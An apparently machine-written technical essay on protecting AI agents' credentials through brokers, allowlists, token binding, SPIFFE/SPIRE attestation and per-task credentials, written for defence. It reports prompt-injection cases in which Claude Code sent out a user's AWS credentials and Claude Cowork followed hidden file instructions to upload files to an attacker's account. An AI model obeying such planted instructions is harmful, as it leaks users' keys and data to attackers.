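A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form, gives them to authorised programs and records who read them. Moving a key there from a `.env` file takes it out of the project folder, where someone might commit it by accident, and lets its owner replace it in one place.

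Even when a key is stored outside the agent's environment, a malicious dependency can still read it if the agent fetches it at startup and keeps it in memory, because the dependency runs in the same process. Many deployment tools make this worse by passing the fetched key to the agent as an environment variable, which puts it back where credential stealers look first.

| Where the key is | Can someone with a copy of the project folder read it? | Can a malicious dependency copy it? | Can a malicious dependency use it? |
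|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets manager, then loaded into the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broker outside the agent's environment | No | No | Yes, within the broker's limits |

A secrets manager can increase exposure. If the agent's identity is allowed to read 40 secrets and the agent loads only three, a malicious dependency can request the other 37. Each agent should therefore be allowed to read only the secrets it uses.

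The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys as unencrypted environment variables. This is partly why the practice remains common. Jin, Guo and Cheung object in *CapSeal* (2026) that the agent can then "both use and reveal" the same credential. Their prototype broker withholds the keys from the agent and offers it specific actions, including running commands on remote machines over SSH.

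Keys in the environment can also leak without any malware. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, accidentally left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment, and during one run an agent printed all four when it listed its environment variables. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send out the employee's AWS credentials. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have blocked every attempt.

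### Disposable environments

A disposable environment lasts for one session or job. Its operator then destroys it, along with any backdoor on its disk. The backdoor from the March LiteLLM release stayed on ordinary machines after users uninstalled the package. In a VM that lasts an hour, it could have run for at most an hour.

How much this helps depends on how long a session keeps the same VM. Anthropic pauses a cloud session's VM after a few minutes without activity, but it saves the files and restores the same VM when the developer sends another message. A developer who returns to one session every day may therefore keep using an infected disk for days. The session gets a new VM only after Anthropic has reclaimed the paused one.

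New sessions also don't always start from a clean disk. Developers can write a setup script that installs packages before Claude starts. Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk after the script runs and starts later sessions from it for about seven days. If a setup script had installed `agent-framework` 1.26.2 at 21:10 on 17 November, the snapshot would have included the malicious `.pth` file. Sessions started as late as 24 November could then have run the malware, even though PyPI had removed the release within the hour. A responder should immediately change the setup script or the list of allowed hosts, which forces Anthropic to build a new snapshot, and abandon the sessions already open.

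Malware can also leave the VM through the repository. Claude Code can run commands from a repository's settings file when a session starts, and it reads standing instructions from other files there. If malware pushes a change to one of these files and a developer merges it, every later session loads the attacker's text or runs the attacker's command. Anthropic expects such persistence to become more common as agents keep more memory between sessions. Developers should review changes to an agent's settings as carefully as changes to a CI workflow.

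### Limits on outgoing connections

Companies can keep malware from sending stolen data to its operator by limiting an environment to a list of approved destinations, called an allowlist. The default list for a new Claude Code cloud environment includes package registries, code hosts, cloud providers and similar services. It doesn't include webhook.site, the only address the November malware sent data to, so that theft would have failed under the default settings.

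The same list includes Amazon's, Google's and Cloudflare's storage services, where anyone can rent space. Malware could upload the repository to the attacker's own account on one of these services, and a filter that checks only the destination couldn't distinguish that account from the company's. Developers can remove the default list and name only the hosts a project needs. Anthropic's platform for building agents has a stricter "limited" setting that allows no hosts until the developer lists some.

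An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, worked this way. An outside researcher put hidden instructions and an API key for their own Anthropic account in a file. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the researcher's account. The allowlist permitted the connection because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination is better understood as a "capability grant", because an attacker can then use everything the destination offers.

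Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The same approach would help with cloud storage, where a proxy could allow only the company's account. This approach requires a proxy that can read the traffic and a rule written for each service.

Some channels stay open by design. Claude Code can communicate with Anthropic's API even when network access is off, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the VM this way. Connectors, which link Claude to outside tools, also bypass the allowlist. In addition, a program can get past a filter that checks only the name of the requested host by naming an approved host to the filter and then asking the server it reaches for a different one.

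A broker keeps keys outside the agent's environment, but the agent still needs to read source code and customer data to do its job, and only connection limits can keep malware from sending those out. Connection limits alone leave the keys readable, so malware that finds one overlooked destination can send them there.

### Tokens bound to a private key

Brokers can't handle every request, and some agents have to hold tokens themselves. Binding a token to a private key makes a copy of the token useless without the key. The two common methods are DPoP, which the IETF's *RFC 9449* (2023) defines, and mutual TLS.

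With DPoP, the program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a message signed with the private key. The login server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each later request, the program signs a new message containing the request's address, its type and the time. The service rejects the request unless the message was signed with the private key that matches the fingerprint in the token.

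Mutual TLS can bind a token to a certificate, as it does for some Google agent tokens. The service then accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate. A broker that decrypts the traffic and opens its own connection to the service must therefore hold the certificate's private key.

The protection this gives depends on where the private key is stored. A malicious dependency can copy a key that the program keeps in a file or in its own memory, and then use the token anywhere until it expires. A security chip prevents the copying, but malware on the machine can still use the chip to sign requests. It could also sign requests in advance, dated for later use. A service can block these by requiring each signature to include a random value it has just issued. The thief's access then ends when the malware loses access to the chip.

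*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes adding rules about what the chip may sign. A separate program would control the chip, sign only for agent processes it had started, and check each request against permissions a person had approved in advance. High-risk actions, such as publishing a package, would need a new approval on the person's phone. The process check would stop unrelated malware under the same user account, but not a malicious dependency, which runs inside a process the program started. The narrow permissions and phone approval are the parts that would help against dependencies. Ganesan has not built a full version, and services would have to support it.

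Ganesan also points out that most brokers still hold bearer tokens, which someone who breaks into the broker can copy.

### Many keys in one place

A broker holds the keys for many agents, so breaking into it can be worth more than breaking into any one agent. Criminals know this and have attacked AI gateways.

On 20 April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its gateway on its own project page, having already fixed it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, anyone who could reach the gateway could read its database, and perhaps change it, without logging in. GitHub's main database listed the flaw on 24 April, and Sysdig captured the first attempt to exploit it on 26 April. Clark (2026) found that the attacker went straight for the three tables containing the gateway's own keys, the provider keys and the gateway's environment variables, and ignored the tables of users and teams. Sysdig saw no sign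 that the attacker had obtained a working key. LiteLLM said the practical impact depended on how each customer had set up the gateway.

Gateways run by third parties carry a further risk because encryption usually ends at the gateway, which lets the operator read prompts, credentials and the model's replies, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). To measure how often operators abuse this access, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free services that route requests to model providers. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into the model's instructions to the agent, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that eighteen services, about 4%, misused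 credentials that passed through them. Most of the services tested were free, so these rates are weak evidence about gateways that companies run themselves.

The gateway can run in secure hardware that keeps its operator from reading the traffic and lets customers verify which program is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes such a system, which blocked all four attacks its developers tried. This design protects against a dishonest operator, but a flaw in the approved program could still expose keys.

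Established companies can lose stored keys too. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised them to replace their keys. Customers of Claude Code's cloud sessions take a similar risk when they store GitHub credentials with Anthropic.

Keeping all the keys in one broker reduces the expected number of stolen keys if the broker is harder to compromise than a typical agent. Suppose a company has N agents with k keys each. Each agent has a probability p of being compromised in a year, and the broker has a probability q. The company expects to lose Nkp keys a year without the broker and Nkq with it, so the broker reduces the expected loss if q is smaller than p.

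That should be achievable, because an agent runs hundreds of packages and reads text from strangers, while a broker can be a small program with few dependencies. The calculation leaves out the worst case, in which a break-in at the broker exposes all Nk keys at once. The company could also lose all the keys when they are spread across agents, if every agent installed the same poisoned package on the same day, as could have happened with LiteLLM.

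The comparison is less favourable for a large gateway with many features and dependencies, especially one reachable from the public internet. Clark recommends keeping gateways on an internal network. Anthropic's experience also supports using well-tested software for the broker. The standard isolation tools in its products held, but a proxy the company had written itself failed in the Cowork attack.

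### Separate duties and short-lived upstream credentials

The damage from a compromised broker also depends on what it stores and how much any one part of it can do. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, proposes splitting the broker in two. One part decides whether to allow a request but has no access to credentials. The other issues short-lived tokens, only after receiving a signed approval from the first. An attacker who takes over the deciding part gets no stored keys, and one who can only send requests to the issuing part can't get a token without an approval.

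Hartman's account omits some limits of this separation. Someone who controls the part that approves requests can approve their own and collect the resulting tokens. Someone who fully controls the part that issues tokens can remove the approval check and use whatever credentials that part holds. The separation makes some break-ins less damaging, but the issuing part still needs the strongest protection.

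The broker has less to store if its upstream credentials are short-lived. It can log in to a cloud provider with its own workload identity and request a new session for each task, so its database contains no permanent cloud key. A thief who copies that database gets, at most, sessions that will soon expire. In Hartman's example, an agent that reads performance data from AWS receives a token that lasts 60 seconds. AWS doesn't issue role sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so the broker would have to enforce the shorter limit itself, for instance with a session policy that denies requests after a set time.

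Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent at that moment gets only this one token and can't reach the agent's database or messaging service. That holds if the attacker copies the token and leaves, but malware that stays in the agent can request the other tokens from the broker, because the agent is allowed to use them. The design addresses this partly by requiring a person to approve risky requests and partly by planting fake credentials that no legitimate task uses. Malware that tries every credential it finds, as the October attacker did with AWS keys, would probably set off an alarm.

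Some services still offer only permanent keys, which the broker has to store. The owner can create a separate key for each agent, with the fewest permissions the service allows and a spending limit if the service offers one. Because no agent has a copy of its key, the broker can replace a key without any change to the agents. Having to make such changes is the main reason owners leave leaked keys in place for years.

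## The bootstrap secret: how a workload proves its identity

A credential broker or secrets manager has to identify the program making a request before it releases a secret. The program usually proves its identity with another credential, which someone has to supply first. HashiCorp, which makes the secrets manager Vault, calls this the "secret zero" problem. If a developer stores that first credential, the bootstrap secret, in a file or environment variable, the program still depends on the kind of long-lived key that the broker was meant to remove.

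Each added layer of protection needs a secret of its own. Suppose the bug-report agent gets its database password from a secrets manager. It logs in to the manager with a token that the CI pipeline delivered, and the pipeline logs in with its own password. Anyone who steals the pipeline's password can get the token and then the database password. SPIFFE's *Solving the Bottom Turtle* describes the same circle, in which protecting secrets requires access control, access control requires identity, and proving identity requires a secret. The title comes from an old joke in which the world rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on without end.

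Bootstrap secrets also tend to be badly protected. According to SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), owners are afraid to replace them, anyone who holds them can use them, and people or setup scripts copy them from place to place. All of this was true of the master key that LiteLLM leaked in May.

A program can avoid storing a bootstrap secret if another system can confirm what it is. In attestation, a trusted system checks facts about a machine or program and issues it an identity if those facts match the expected values.

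### How SPIRE identifies a machine

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and giving them short-lived identity documents, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. SPIRE has a central server, which signs the documents, and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called the SPIRE agent, but it is not an AI agent.

An administrator first registers each program that should have an identity. A registration entry pairs a name, such as `spiffe://example.com/bug-agent`, with the facts a process must match to receive that name.

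The SPIRE agent then has to prove which machine it is on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how this works on AWS:

1. The SPIRE agent gets an instance identity document from AWS, which describes the machine.
2. It sends the document to the SPIRE server.
3. The server checks the document with AWS and looks up further facts, such as the machine's tags.
4. The server gives the SPIRE agent an identity of its own and the registration entries that apply to that machine.

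Nobody has to put a secret on the machine beforehand. But the SPIRE agent also needs to verify the server, because an impostor could hand out false identities. The agent normally starts with a copy of the server's public certificates. These aren't secret, but an attacker who can replace them can impersonate the server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* therefore tells administrators to copy the certificates securely before the agent starts.

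### How SPIRE identifies a process

When the bug-report agent needs its identity, it connects to the SPIRE agent on the same machine without a password. The SPIRE agent uses the operating system's kernel to identify the process that opened the connection, then looks up facts about that process, which can include its user account and the program's location on disk. In Kubernetes, they can also include its namespace (a named section of the cluster), service account and container image. If the process matches every fact in a registration entry, the SPIRE agent gives it the identity.

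The identity document is either a certificate with a private key, which the program uses to prove its identity when it opens a connection, or a signed bearer token. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for the certificate and five minutes for the token. The SPIRE agent normally renews a certificate halfway through its life, so a certificate has 30 to 60 minutes left when a program requests it.

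SPIRE gives the private key to the process, so a malicious dependency there can copy it along with the certificate.

According to *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), programs commonly use these documents to log in to secrets managers. SPIRE doesn't store passwords itself, so if the bug-report agent's database accepts only a password, the agent still needs a secrets manager or broker. However, it no longer needs a stored credential to log in to one.

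### Starting with a stored or single-use secret

A stored secret is the easiest way for a workload to prove its identity, but it is also the easiest to steal. An attacker who reads it once, in any file, log or backup that contains a copy, can then use it from another machine.

Some systems have few alternatives to a stored secret. In the forum thread *How to securely authenticate Vault Agent for long-running apps*, someone working on an isolated banking system asked how a program could keep logging in to Vault without a secret on its disk. The machine had no cloud or Kubernetes identity to use instead.

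Wrapping a secret reduces the risk during delivery. OpenBao's *Response wrapping* describes how the open-source secrets manager keeps the real secret and issues a token that can retrieve it once, usually within a short time. A deployment tool passes the token to the new program, which exchanges it for the secret.

If a thief uses the token first, the program's own attempt fails. OpenBao recommends investigating such a failure immediately, but by then the thief already has the secret. A careful thief could also retrieve the secret, wrap it again and pass on the new token, so that the program's attempt still succeeds. Before using a token, the program should therefore check OpenBao's record of which request created it, because a rewrapped secret normally has a different origin.

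The tool that delivers the token needs protection too. In HashiCorp's *Secure introduction of Vault clients*, this tool already has privileged access to Vault, so anyone who takes it over can create valid credentials. In *AppRole response wrapping without trusted orchestrator in between*, a forum user objected that using a proxy to deliver wrapped tokens would move the secret zero problem to the proxy. That is true, but a company can guard one proxy more closely than secrets stored on every machine.

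Wrapping also no longer protects the secret once the program has retrieved it, and the secret may be a permanent key. SPIRE avoids this problem by using join tokens for machines that no platform can identify. A join token works once, expires after ten minutes by default, and gives the SPIRE agent a short-lived identity that it can renew.

### Starting with a platform or hardware identity

A cloud or CI platform can confirm a program's identity because the platform started the machine or job the program runs in. Vault can check an AWS machine's identity with AWS and learn its account, network and machine image before issuing a token. A GitHub job can similarly prove its identity with an OIDC token. To get a token this way, an attacker has to run code on the machine or in the job, or take over an account that can create or change them.

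A thief can still copy a token or document that the platform issues. Vega notes that some ways of proving a machine's identity are safe to use only once, so SPIRE agents can renew their certificates without repeating the original proof.

SPIFFE's objection to relying on a cloud provider's attestation is that it makes the provider the real root of trust. The objection matters to a company that runs its own machines or uses several clouds. For an agent running on AWS, trusting AWS's attestation adds little risk, because AWS already controls the machine.

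Hardware attestation relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose private keys never leave it. The SPIRE server encrypts a challenge that only one particular chip can decrypt. The server identifies the chip by its manufacturer's certificate or from a list the company made when setting up its machines. An attacker who copies the machine's disk and memory can't impersonate the machine from other hardware.

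This proves which machine is making the request, but not what software it runs. AWS (2025) introduced a method that also checks the software. A customer builds a machine image and keeps a measurement of its contents, a value that changes if the contents change. A virtual TPM lets others compare a running machine with that measurement. The customer can then allow AWS's key management service to decrypt a secret only if the machine matches the measurement. According to AWS, the service also encrypts its reply to a public key in the machine's attestation document, so someone who intercepts the reply can't read it.

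Such a check would catch an altered image, but not malware included when the image was built. If a company had built its image with `agent-framework` 1.26.2, the expected measurement would have included the malware. The check would normally also miss a package that the agent installs after the machine starts, because it relies on measurements made at startup.

| Way to start | What an attacker must control | Can they copy it off the machine? | Whom the owner must trust |
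|---|---|---|---|
| Stored secret | Any place with a copy | Yes, and it works until someone revokes it | Everyone who handles it |
| Single-use wrapped secret | The delivery route, or the tool that delivers it | Yes, but it works only once | The delivery tool and the secrets manager |
| Cloud or CI identity | Code on the machine or in the job, or the platform account | Only the issued token, which expires | The platform |
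| Hardware attestation | The running machine | Not the chip's key, but often the credentials obtained with it | The chip maker and whoever approves the machines |

### A malicious dependency shares the identity

None of these methods can distinguish an agent from its dependencies. If a malicious package in the bug-report agent requests an identity from SPIRE, the kernel correctly identifies the agent's process as the source of the request, and every fact SPIRE checks matches. Malware that starts a separate process usually gets the same result, because the new process has the same user account and container. The November malware in Microsoft's package requested Azure tokens in much the same way.

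Attestation replaces the stored bootstrap secret with the ability to run code in the right place. A thief can use this ability but can't post it online or sell it. After someone removes the malware, the thief's access lasts only until the last certificate expires, whereas a copied bootstrap secret would keep working until someone revoked it.

An attacker who controls a machine can get the identities of multiple programs on it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, tested this on a Kubernetes machine running SPIRE. With root access, its researchers made their own process appear to belong to another container, and the SPIRE agent gave them that container's identity. They then wrote a tool that uses this method to collect every identity on a machine. Unit 42 has not seen attackers use the technique, but recommends assuming that anyone with root access to a machine can obtain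 all its identities.

### Splitting the agent into separate processes

If a dependency shares its process's identity, giving each process less to do should limit the damage. The bug-report agent could run as four processes: one to read reports and call the model, one to look up customers, one to propose code changes and one to save logs. Each would have its own identity, and the database would accept only the customer-lookup process.

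Suppose the poisoned date package is in the first process. It can get that process's identity, but the database rejects that identity. It can still request customer records from the lookup process, because the agent needs to make those requests. If the lookup process restricts them as a broker could, the malware is held to the same limits. But splitting the agent achieves almost nothing if the lookup process runs any query it receives.

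The split also fails if all four processes install the same packages, because the poisoned package would then run in each and collect all four identities. The lookup process should therefore have very few dependencies.

Separate processes also need security boundaries between them. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, treat an application and the proxy that handles its identity as one workload, because both generally run inside the same security boundary. The four processes need separate user accounts or containers, and registration entries that distinguish them. The most sensitive process may need its own machine because of what root access allows.

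The extra load on SPIRE would be small. A thousand agents with four processes each have 4,000 certificates, and renewing each every 30 minutes takes just over two signatures a second. SPIRE's default limit is 500 a second from each network address.

The main drawback of this split is the extra engineering work. Developers have to maintain several container images, design the requests that pass between processes and trace failures across them. SPIFFE (2020) considered a similar split inside SPIRE itself, to contain possible flaws in its certificate handling, and suggested that the benefit might not yet justify the effort. The case for splitting is stronger for an AI agent that runs hundreds of outside packages. Even so, it makes sense to start by separating only the process with the most dangerous access.

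### Trust in the issuer

Anyone who controls the SPIRE server can create any identity it is allowed to issue. Vega warns that an attacker who gets into the server's database could register their own programs or add their own signing keys to the ones other programs trust. If the server gets its authority from another certificate authority, compromising that authority affects every identity issued under it. Vega suggests splitting programs into smaller groups with separate authorities, so that one compromise doesn't expose them all.

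SPIRE's signing keys last 24 hours by default, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen one. A false registration entry can do more lasting damage, because the server keeps issuing valid identities under it until someone removes the entry.

SPIFFE recommends keeping registration entries as text files in version control and argues that this leaves nothing to leak. The files don't need to be secret, but anyone who can change them can give a program a new identity. The attacker who controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organisation in October could have changed such files if the company had kept them there. The files need at least as much protection as the code that publishes releases.

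### An over-broad rule and its correction

Unit 42's demonstration includes a registration entry that accepts any program in the namespace "default" with the service account "default". That is fine for a test but would be too broad for a production agent. Kubernetes uses both values when a developer doesn't choose others, so a forgotten test program could receive the agent's identity.

Vega gives a much narrower example for a payments service, which must match four facts. The same approach would work for the customer-lookup process:

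| Fact | Over-broad rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Any in the cluster | In the network security group for this agent |
| Namespace | `default` | `bug-agent` |
| Service account | `default` | `customer-lookup` |
| Container image | Any | The ID of the approved image |

The image check matters because someone who can start programs in the `bug-agent` namespace can often choose which service account those programs use. With the check, they can't get the identity by running a different image. But someone has to update the rule at every release.

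Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes an alternative that checks the image's signature, so new releases from an approved signer work without a change to the rule. But a rule that accepted LiteLLM's signatures would also have accepted October's malicious images, because the company's own pipeline had signed them. A rule that specified the previous image's ID would have rejected them until somebody approved the update.

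Even the corrected rule would not stop Unit 42's technique. The SPIRE agent looks up the Kubernetes facts for whichever container the process appears to belong to, so an attacker with root access can match all of them.

The company also has to decide what each identity may do, and the database or other service has to enforce that decision because SPIRE doesn't. If the database lets `customer-lookup` read and change every table, the program has too much access, however precise its registration entry is. The database should let it read customer records and nothing else.

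### A new identity for every task

SPIFFE is one candidate for identifying AI agents. Kasselman presented it at an IETF meeting in Madrid in July 2025 as an alternative to API keys that leaves programs with no standing access (*SPIFFE at the BotAuth BoF*). But a program's SPIFFE identity covers all the tasks it handles, and an agent may work for hundreds of customers in a day.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes a broker that issues each credential for one agent, one task and one run. The orchestrator, the program that starts the agent, would send the broker details of the task. For a bug report, the broker might issue a credential that can read one customer's record and push to one branch. The credential would expire when the task ends.

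Artis, in *Stop Credentialing Your AI Agents Like It's 2019*, gives the example of an agent that runs for two minutes with a credential that lasts 60. If malware copies the credential at the start, the thief can use it for 58 minutes after the agent finishes. A two-minute credential would remove that extra time.

This works only if each task also gets a fresh environment. If one process handles 20 bug reports in a row, malware inside it can collect a new credential with each report.

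Somebody also has to decide which permissions each task needs. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that companies can't set the right permissions in advance because nobody can predict what an agent will do. Issuing a credential at the start of each task has the same problem, since the agent hasn't yet decided what to do. If the agent can request more permissions during the task, an attacker may use a bug report to trick it into requesting too many. Fixed permissions work well for handling a bug report, where the customer and repository are known, but less well for open-ended research.

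The orchestrator also needs a credential, which must let it request access for any task. If it uses a stored key, that key becomes the new bootstrap secret, and stealing it gives an attacker more access than stealing any one task's credential. LiteLLM's master key gave access to a platform that ran agents in a similar way. An orchestrator should therefore log in with a platform or hardware identity.

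SPIRE can give each task its own identity, but it wasn't designed around that use. It can't distinguish two copies of an AI agent working for different customers unless each task runs in a separate container or has some other attribute that SPIRE can check. By default, the server refreshes its entries every five seconds, and SPIRE's own agents fetch changes at the same interval. A new identity may therefore take about ten seconds to become available, which is a noticeable delay for a two-minute task.

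A broker could instead request identities on behalf of the AI agents it manages. With SPIRE's older method, the broker can impersonate any program whose identity it can obtain, and may also supply the facts that SPIRE relies on. A newer interface, still experimental in 2026, makes the SPIRE agent check those facts, so a compromised broker has fewer ways to falsify them.

The attacks of 2026 provide some indirect evidence in favor of tying credentials to a single task. GitHub's job tokens work this way, and those in the archive of data stolen in March were already useless to a buyer. But while a job was running, the malware could still use its token for anything the job was allowed to do. CI jobs also repeat the same steps, so their permissions are easier to set than those of an AI agent whose work changes from task to task, and the results may not carry over to such agents.
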